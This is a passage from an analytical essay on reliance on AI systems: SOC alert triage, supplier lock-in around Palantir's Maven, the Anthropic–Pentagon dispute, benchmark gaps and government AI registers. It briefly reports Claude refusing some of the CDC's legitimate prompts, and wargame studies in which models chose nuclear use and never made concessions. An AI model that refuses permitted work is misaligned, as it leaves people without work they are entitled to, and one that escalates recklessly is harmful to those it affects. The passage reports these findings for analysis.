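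Automatic closing should therefore be compared with what the staff would manage without it. If analysts in the invented SOC can read 1,000 alerts a day and pick them at random, they will miss an average of nine of the 10 daily attacks. With the software, they miss an average of half an attack a day. Simple priority rules would narrow the gap, but the software could make many mistakes and still be an improvement.

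A security operations center (SOC) may let software isolate suspicious laptops because the response must be fast, and let it close alerts because there are too many for analysts to review. If the software isolates a laptop by mistake, the owner will report it as soon as she can't work. Closing an alert looks less drastic, but nobody reports the mistake when the software closes the wrong one. A SOC that requires approval for every isolation but doesn't check closed alerts is therefore using human oversight where mistakes are easiest to notice anyway.

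### The CrowdStrike outage

Security software needs deep access to a computer to stop an attack, and that access is a risk even when no AI is making decisions. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its Falcon software to Windows computers around the world. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

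A faulty update caused the crashes, not an AI decision. CrowdStrike's analysis found that the update relied on 21 pieces of input while the software supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have. The company's automated checks had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they restarted and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one.

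Thousands of organisations had bought the software independently, but their computers failed together because they had all received the same file. In the formula for shared errors in finance, the correlation was close to 1. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first.

Staged release works well for crashes, which people notice immediately. If a supplier released a new triage model that wrongly closed one kind of alert, nothing would crash, and the first group of customers would see only a shorter queue. The supplier would have to check a sample of the closed alerts at each stage before it could safely release the model to everyone else.

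## Suppliers' power and the cost of removing a system

An unhappy customer can threaten to leave, but the supplier will take the threat seriously only if the customer could realistically carry it out. Switching cost is the money, time and skill needed to replace a system, and the risk involved. It tends to rise as an organisation builds the system more deeply into its work.

Suppose the benefits office pays €400,000 a year for its software, and a rival offers an equally good system for €300,000. These figures and those in the table are invented.

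| Part of the switching cost | What the office has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats | Convert old claims and scores for the new system | €150,000 |
| Connected tools | Rebuild the links to payments, tax records and letters | €250,000 |
| Retraining | Teach officials what the new screens and scores mean | €120,000 |
| Security approval | Test the new system and get permission to use it | €130,000 |
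| Lost manual skill | Teach officials to sort claims by hand again, in case the change goes wrong | €50,000 |
| Risk of a gap in service | Run both systems side by side for several months | €200,000 |
| Total | | €900,000 |

The rival would save the office €500,000 over five years, so the office stays. Ignoring interest, a customer has no financial reason to leave as long as:

> yearly saving × years of use < switching cost

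The present supplier could therefore charge up to €180,000 a year more than its rival over five years. It could also use this advantage in other ways, such as answering complaints slowly or changing the model without much notice.

### What replacing Maven would involve

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the switching cost for Palantir's Maven, but the same six parts give some idea of how large that cost is.

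Even if the military owns all the data that Maven combines, a rival would have to redo much of the work of combining that data and rebuild the links to weapons systems. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. The military can't fall back on any of those systems that it has shut down.

If each of Maven's 100,000 users needed two days to learn a replacement, the training would take 200,000 working days, or about 900 person-years.

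Security approval could take longer than the training. An official must authorise each system before it runs on a military network. Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations.

If the software became unavailable, staff would struggle to do its work by hand. The 20 people in the Army's targeting exercises, for example, couldn't do the work of 2,000 without it, even if they remembered the old methods perfectly.

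### Maven's contracts and budget

In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year Maven contract for thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth up to $480 million. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised that limit to $1.3 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven.

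In July 2025 the Army also merged 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement, which lasts up to 10 years and caps spending at $10 billion. The Army says the cap is not a commitment to spend, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). The Army expects the agreement to make buying faster and cheaper. Other Pentagon agencies can use it too, which makes Palantir an easy choice for offices that need to buy quickly.

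These contracts don't prove that the military can't drop Palantir. Maven's contract ceiling may have risen simply because more people wanted to use the system, and Palantir still has to compete for some work. In September 2026 it won a $48.1 million contract to replace nine ammunition-management systems after a six-week, three-phase competition. One criterion was skill at combining data from different older systems, according to Military Times' *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026). Palantir had done a lot of this work under earlier contracts, which may have helped it win.

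On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, an established programme with its own place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that his memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including one to move the programme's administration from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office.

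It is unclear whether the order fully took effect on time. The Pentagon appointed a new Maven programme director in the summer, but on 22 September Harper still described the change as one Feinberg had directed officials to complete. No public confirmation of its completion seems to have followed.

"Permanent" funding also needs a yearly vote. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to give more people access to Maven. In November, Congress had not yet passed that year's defence budget, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to Banner & Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Congress could cut the programme, but its members would have to answer for the effect on those 100,000 users.

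### Evidence that people lose skills

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations the doctors did without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

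The fall is consistent with doctors having come to rely on the AI, but the study can't prove that they had. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways they couldn't adjust for. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may miss more. The study covered only three months on either side of the change and didn't test whether the doctors' skills would return with practice.

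Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

If that pattern holds elsewhere, a benefits official might still know how to fill in the forms but have lost the habit of noticing a strange payslip. But neither study looked at benefit claims or military targeting, and people in those jobs may have more or less chance to keep their skills.

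### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Replacing one component of a system can also be difficult. Because Claude worked inside Maven, the Pentagon depended on Anthropic as well as Palantir.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out most of the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits technically.

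In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

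On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. He said that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services during that time.

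The war on Iran began the next day, with Claude still in use. The Pentagon was relying on a supplier in wartime while calling it a risk to national security. The six months suggest that removing Claude at once would have been disruptive, though they could also reflect ordinary caution.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, or by early September. But on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still emailing Amodei about draft contract language, and wrote that they were "very close here".

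Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. The California court temporarily blocked one on 26 March, as Anthropic's brief in the other case noted (Anthropic, 2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court reviewing the other designation, refused to suspend it. The court gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

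The courts went on to reach opposite results:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law behind this designation concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no sound basis for treating Anthropic as one.
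- On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Lin emphasised that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, but the D.C. Circuit considered the next version, which Anthropic could train to refuse certain tasks. The majority wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

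Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and that on 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit to refuse. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

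For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon "continue to remove" the models, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling came more than three weeks after the 180-day deadline, so the removal had probably not finished. According to National Law Review, contractors may not know whether the ban covers an accounting tool powered by Claude, or other companies' software with Claude inside it. It adds that some may remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

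The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports in the California court record.

### Who should set the limits of use

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint must decide how the military uses lawful tools. Hegseth said no vendor would hold "any veto power" over his department. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. A commander under attack can't wait for a software company to answer. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that a vendor's control over lawful uses makes operations uncertain.

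Anthropic based its case partly on its knowledge of its product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey it would permit too much. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) also points out that software companies routinely limit how their products are used.

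Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer may well know better than a general how often its model fails, but that doesn't give it special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Congress is better placed to settle that, although a company can reasonably refuse to take part in the meantime.

Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. If that had been easy, it could have switched in the autumn of 2025, and the disagreement might have ended there. The designation went further than a change of supplier by also restricting Anthropic's business with other contractors.

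Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review says the majority's reading could cover any supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying or can send software updates, which almost every software company can do.

### Farrell and Newman's account of leverage

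In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how control of a network's hubs becomes power over those who depend on it. They argue that global networks often grow around a few hubs because new users want to join where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut opponents off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

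Americans for Responsible Innovation says only a handful of providers build the foundation models that other sectors depend on. The models that British financial firms use remotely also come mostly from a few providers.

The two effects poorly describe Claude's use at the Pentagon. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it had no panopticon, and it could not switch off a deployed model. It could still refuse to supply the next one, which is a slow chokepoint. An ordinary cloud customer is more exposed to its supplier's decisions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and there was no sign of bad intent, but the agency's work had depended on safeguards that Anthropic designed for the general public.

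Farrell and Newman's account fits better if the state has the leverage. Washington put pressure on a company under its jurisdiction, much as their theory predicts. A foreign hospital or bank that uses an American model depends on both the company and the government that can give the company orders. The account explains less about Palantir's position, which comes from the cost to a customer of removing Palantir's system and would exist even if Palantir had only one customer.

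### Remedies and their limits

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can run a copy. The developer can't withdraw that copy, and the customer can retrain it without permission. But the customer needs computers and staff to run it, which is expensive for secret work because the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres under a programme called "AI Arsenal", according to Harper. An open-weight model could replace Claude inside Maven, but the military would still depend on Palantir for Maven.

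A second supplier makes the threat to leave more credible. The benefits office could send a tenth of its claims through a rival's system, so that the rival's links and security approval were already in place. If that cost €80,000 a year, the office would be paying for the ability to switch, which it might never use. Keeping a second supplier works better for a language model, which the office can replace without changing the interface its staff use, than for a platform that holds all its data. A second supplier also doesn't guarantee independent judgement, since models from different suppliers can share mistakes, as the correlated failures in finance show.

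An exit clause can require the supplier to hand over data in a documented format, keep the service running for six months and help its successor. Suppliers will probably charge something for this, and will be most willing to agree before the customer depends on them. But an exit clause can't create a competitor or bring back an old system that the customer has shut down.

Manual drills preserve some skills. If 30 officials each spent one day a quarter sorting claims without software, the drills would take 120 working days a year. The pilot study suggests the drills should include spotting problems and deciding what to do next, as well as carrying out familiar steps. The office would also learn how many claims it could handle in an emergency, which might be far fewer than the 10,000 it receives each month.

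As a broader remedy, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. It argues that AI meets the four tests CISA has proposed for a new sector: it provides common functions, its disruption would do debilitating harm, existing rules don't manage the risks, and coordination would help. The sector would include model developers, data centres and chip makers, with CISA leading on cyber threats. Designation can bring free security software, threat intelligence and help after an attack, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

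That could help a hospital whose model supplier came under attack, but it would not make it easier for the hospital to leave that supplier. Closer ties between government and the largest AI companies could even strengthen those companies' position.

Former officials also doubt that a new sector would work smoothly. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure security at the Department of Homeland Security, predicts that agencies would fight over which of them should lead it. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, says the existing 16 sectors already function very differently from one another. Both expect leading AI developers to receive critical-infrastructure status eventually. That may not require a new sector, because a programme the department introduced in July 2026 lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing ones.

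## What public benchmarks leave unmeasured

A customer that wants to replace its supplier has to judge whether a rival's system is better, and a benchmark score is often the easiest figure to find. Suppose the benefits office wants a new language model to write its case summaries, and one model scores 95% on a public test while another scores 93%. The office can't tell from these scores which model would serve it better, because the testers ran both without the office's data feeds and tools. They also chose cases unlike the office's, counted every error equally and left out the official who reads the summary. They may even have tested a different version of the model from the one the office would get.

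### The model outside its system

A tester usually sends a question straight to the model, so the score leaves out mistakes made before a question reaches it, such as the misread payslip. Testing the model alone can also underrate a system that performs better because it has tools such as power-flow software. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice on nuclear policy. They warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the base models they tested.

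Benchmark questions also tend to be tidier than real cases. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks use clean data and unambiguous tasks, while in war the enemy constantly tries to hide its intentions.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how this difference affects military advice. The researchers wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, and removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the tactical details or added contradictory reports from apparently credible sources. They call the drop in performance caused by missing information catastrophic. Even the complete scenarios are neater than what a commander would see, because the researchers had checked the facts and used an AI model to resolve conflicts between historical accounts.

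### Errors with unequal costs

Weighting all errors equally can rank two models in the wrong order. In an invented example, two models each handle 10,000 cases. A critical error, such as a summary that leads an official to refuse an eligible family, does 1,000 units of harm, and any other error, such as a misspelt street name, does one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 700 |
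| Score | 95% | 93% |
| Critical errors | 20 | 5 |
| Other errors | 480 | 695 |
| Total cost | 20,480 | 5,695 |

Model A has the higher score, but its errors cost 3.6 times as much. The result depends on the price of a critical error. If that price is k, model A costs more when:

> 20k + 480 > 5k + 695

Model B is the better choice whenever k is above about 14.3, so the office doesn't need to know the exact value of k. It should choose model B if it thinks a wrong refusal is at least 15 times as bad as a misspelt street. An ordinary benchmark score counts the two errors equally (k = 1), usually without anyone having decided that it should.

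Testers could miss the difference in a small test even if they recorded which errors were critical. On 500 cases, model A would average one critical error and model B would average 0.25. Testers would need many more cases, or a set that included more of the situations where critical errors happen.

Many tests also give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Suppose a model is unsure about 100 claims and would get 30 right by guessing. It scores 30 points if it guesses and none if it passes the claims to a person. The office would probably prefer that the model pass them on, because guessing leaves the office with 70 wrong answers that look as confident as the right ones.

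### The missing user and the unknown version

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the biggest weakness of benchmarks may be that they can't account for how people interpret AI output and act on it. It distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, from second-order effects, which follow when people use the system over time. Benchmarks measure first-order effects. But an accurate summary does little good if officials ignore it, and even summaries that are usually accurate can do harm if officials stop opening the original documents.

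The version matters because suppliers update their models and customers adapt them. A military unit with no reliable internet connection might run a small model on its own hardware, or compress a larger one by quantization, which stores the model's learned numbers less precisely. Li and colleagues found that performance fell sharply at 4 bits, where each stored number can take only 16 values. The small models they tested for local hardware broke the laws of war in nearly 70% of cases, while the best closed models, which normally run in data centres, mostly complied. A general who saw only a developer's best score would learn little about the version the unit was using.

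### CSIS's count of defence benchmarks

CSIS estimates that only about 2% of benchmark studies for language models concern defence. The estimate comes from what it calls a simple search of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. CSIS counted 54 benchmark studies from 2022 and 8,208 from 2025. If the 2% share held in 2025, about 160 of those papers concerned defence. Most of the defence benchmarks cover text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, so even fewer deal with planning or targeting.

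The count is a rough indicator. CSIS doesn't list its search terms or explain how it decided that a paper concerned defence. A simple search could include papers that only report a benchmark result, and miss those that test a militarily useful skill without mentioning the military. It also can't find classified tests or those that companies don't publish. 2% isn't obviously too low, since nobody has established what the right share would be. CSIS also has an interest in the answer, because the article proposes that CSIS lead a new set of defence benchmarks.

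### Advice in diplomatic and nuclear crises

Two of the article's authors had already helped build such a test with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into the same scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

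In escalation scenarios with two options, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The smaller of two Llama 3.1 models was much more likely to recommend force than the larger one, so knowing a model's family isn't enough to predict what it will recommend.

The results also depended on which options the test offered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards escalation when it could choose only between using force and not using it. When the researchers added a threat of force as a third option, it mostly chose the threat. Neither version included other options a planner may have, such as negotiating, waiting or asking for more intelligence.

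The nuclear benchmark of August 2026 has 151 scenarios and tests consistency more thoroughly. Jensen and colleagues put each of 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a staff officer who asked only once might not discover this inconsistency.

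The advice also depended on the country. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States, which usually had the lowest rate. In the earlier benchmark, models had been more forceful towards the United States than towards Russia or China. Both results can be right because the questions and models had changed, but neither supports a general claim about which countries get aggressive advice. Some differences may reflect real policy. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

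Crisis simulations let models react to each other over many turns. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of the games without one.

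These figures are hard to reconcile with the nuclear benchmark, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use and no model did so in more than 2% of answers. Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would do so at least once in more than a quarter of 16-turn games, which is still well short of 86%. The rest of the gap could come from the newer version of Claude, pressure from an opponent, or the difference between leading a country and advising one.

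It is also unclear whether people would do better. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, though they cite a wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) reports that systematic comparisons between models and people in realistic simulations are scarce.

None of these tests resembles the work language models reportedly did inside Maven, such as summarising documents. A test closer to the Minab error would give a model a target file with an old military label, a newer satellite image and an analyst's note, and count how often it flagged the discrepancy.

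### Grid and weather benchmarks

The public test for electricity is more realistic, because software can simulate how power flows through a grid. The French grid operator RTE and its partners run a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition. Each AI agent had to keep a synthetic grid supplied for a simulated week, making a decision every five minutes. The agent could reroute power or change how much the power stations produced. In one of the two tracks, an opponent also disconnected heavily loaded lines.

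Each agent's score was its average over 24 test weeks. An agent got 0 for doing as well as one that took no action, 80 for completing the week, and up to 20 more for cutting costs. An agent from the Chinese company Baidu won the track with the opponent, averaging 59.26. No agent earned any of the points for cutting costs.

In that track, every agent failed to complete the same nine of the 24 weeks. Almost all nine were in winter, when demand was higher. The average gives a winter week the same weight as a mild one, although a blackout in freezing weather is likely to do more harm. A grid operator would learn more from the list of failed weeks than from the score of 59.26. The other track tested unfamiliar mixes of energy sources, and all seven of its unfinished weeks had high shares of renewable power.

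Unlike real operators, the agents could also see the complete state of the grid at every step, so they never had to deal with a frozen sensor feed. *RL2Grid* (2025), a later benchmark built on the same simulator, describes the available demand and generation data as representing "ideal conditions". *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls the gap between the simulator's test cases and real grids a significant challenge.

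Weather benchmarks have a similar problem. Researchers often score AI weather models against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that divides the world into squares about 31 km wide. Each square covers roughly 1,000 square kilometres, far more than a wind or solar farm usually occupies. Scores averaged over the whole globe also include large areas of ocean where nobody generates electricity.

The harm a forecast error causes depends on more than its size. Over much of a wind turbine's range, output rises with roughly the cube of wind speed. If the forecast is 8 metres per second and the wind blows at 9, the turbine produces about 42% more power than expected. At 15 metres per second, most turbines are already at full power, so the same error barely affects the power forecast. Near 25, many turbines shut down to prevent damage, so a small error can lead an operator to expect full power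 and get none. A weather model could therefore improve its average score while making a grid operator's power forecasts worse.

### Secret tests and who runs them

Operators may have tested their systems even where no public benchmark exists. The Pentagon had figures in 2024 for how often Maven identified objects correctly, and Sophos has measured how many alerts its software wrongly closes. An operator can test the version it runs, using its own staff and confidential data, so a good internal test can avoid all five problems.

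Publishing results can also help an adversary. Anyone who read about Maven's low accuracy in bad weather had a reason to wait for bad weather before moving missile launchers. If testers publish their questions, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues withheld the complete set of foreign-policy scenarios, and Li and colleagues dropped scenarios that a model seemed to have memorised.

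These are good reasons for keeping some details secret. But if an organisation publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its system passed its tests, failed them or was never tested. They have to trust the testers, so it matters who the testers answer to.

Internal testers know the system and can use real data, but their managers may already have promised that it works. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 because it did not want the armed services to be the only judges of their own weapons. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to about 45, from a reported 94, saying that an internal review had found redundant functions. The services run most of the tests themselves, so we can't tell from the cut how much testing stopped, but it left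 about half as many people to check the services' work less than a year before the Iran war.

Regulators have more distance from the project. Bank supervisors can ask to see a lender's validation records, and Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority was able to examine classified information about the welfare department's model. But a regulator may have few people who can test such a model. No outside regulator routinely approves American military software before commanders use it.

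Outsiders with security clearance, such as university researchers, could add expertise and detachment. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever provides access. They also need the means to run and repeat the tests, and enough lasting support to continue.

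Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. None involved secret military systems, but the division of work is relevant. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, while Britain and Singapore led the main testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models. Among the African projects, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, data or access it needed were at most partly independent.

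A defence ministry could easily reproduce this arrangement by letting outsiders write the questions while its own staff ran the system and reported the scores. The outsiders would have no way to check whether the staff had used the current version of the system or left out bad results. The ministry could also end the outsiders' access after an unwelcome report, and fear of that might influence what they wrote.

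### Trials with and without AI

CSIS recommends "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI. Microsoft's trials with security analysts were uplift studies. The earlier experiments on recommendations mostly measured whether AI changed people's decisions. If the organisers already know the right answers, a trial can also show whether the decisions improved.

In this invented trial, 60 analysts each review the same 100 target files, with 14 minutes per file. Ten of the files contain outdated information. The organisers randomly divide the analysts into three groups of 20.

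| Group | Outdated files missed, out of 10 | Sound files wrongly rejected, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 9 |
| AI with current data | 1 | 6 |
| AI with one data feed frozen | 5 | 6 |

The AI helps the analysts when its data is current. When a feed freezes, they miss more outdated files than the group without AI, perhaps because they expect a warning and don't get one. If the feed is frozen for a share q of the files, analysts with AI miss 1 + 4q outdated files on average, which is fewer than the group without AI as long as q is below one half. A two-group trial without the frozen-feed group would have measured only the benefit.

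The trial takes 1,400 hours of analysts' time, while a program can put 500 benchmark questions to a model in minutes. This difference helps explain why benchmarks are much more common. People may also work more carefully when they know someone is testing them. CSIS suggests using wargames and digital replicas of real operations, where an organisation can add time pressure and faulty data without endangering anyone.

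### Confidential tests with published summaries

An organisation can keep the test cases secret and still publish a summary. For the trial above, it could name the software version, the date, the number of files and the testers. It could report that analysts using AI missed between 5% and 15% of outdated files when the data was current, and between 40% and 60% when a feed froze. If the summary didn't identify the feed or describe the files, an adversary would learn that outdated data is a weakness, but not how to freeze the feed.

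A summary can mislead if the organisation runs five tests and publishes only the best result. To prevent this, it could give its test plan to an auditor or a congressional committee before starting and promise to report every result. The committee could then check privately that the summary fairly reflected the full results. The organisation would also have to repeat the test after a major update, because the published figures would otherwise describe software it no longer uses.

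The number of test cases is especially important when a summary reports no critical errors. A system with a true critical error rate of 1% would still make none in 300 realistic tests about 5% of the time, so testers who see that result can't confidently rule out a rate just below 1%. Across the 13,000 targets that the United States struck in Iran, a 1% error rate would mean 130 critical errors.

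## What registers, inventories and incident reports reveal

Outsiders must know that an AI system exists before they can ask how it performed in its tests. Several governments now publish registers or inventories of the AI systems their departments use. How much these reveal depends on who has to report, what an entry contains, who is exempt and who checks.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
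|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Federal agencies | Central government | Suppliers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them |
| Main gaps | Defence, intelligence, most research | Police and local government may choose | Military uses are exempt, police and migration entries are secret, infrastructure entries are national |
| Who checks | The White House budget office reviews what agencies submit | Each organisation maps its own tools | National authorities |

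Private companies run many banks and power grids, but only suppliers in the EU have to report to any of these registers. Other officials sometimes look at private operators. New York, for example, has audited its utilities' use of AI, according to Utility Dive.

### The US federal inventory

The latest American inventory, for 2025, has 3,611 entries. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) give different growth rates, 70% and 105% respectively. GovExec compares the 2025 total with an early count of 1,757 for 2024. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the rise 69%.

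Even 69% probably overstates how much more AI the government uses. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much and that it had started to include research projects. Without NASA, the rise is 51%. Many entries also cover AI that agencies are still developing or trying out, and about 9% cover systems they have retired.

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for federal AI inventories. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, so the department's Maven system, which has 100,000 users, has no entry. The guidance also excludes most research, basic or applied, and AI in national security systems at other agencies.

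Agencies can report some common uses of commercial AI just once for the whole agency, unless a use is high-impact. These uses include summarising long reports, sorting incoming emails and managing cybersecurity controls. A security team's alert filter could therefore appear in the inventory only in a general statement that the agency uses AI for cybersecurity.

### The high-impact label

Federal agencies have to follow extra safety rules for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "the principal basis" for a decision that seriously affects people's rights or safety. Agencies labeled 445 inventory entries (12%) as high-impact, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis of three years of inventories by the think tank Brookings. In 2024, agencies had to flag AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and they flagged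 16.5% of entries.

The new test is poorly suited to decision support. In the invented benefits office, an official decides each of the 600 claims in the queue, so a manager could argue that the risk score isn't the principal basis for any refusal, even if the official would never have opened the file without the score.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 inventory entries across two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk status, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The 32 include machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. Agents may well make every decision about a threat, but triage affects which threats they look at first.

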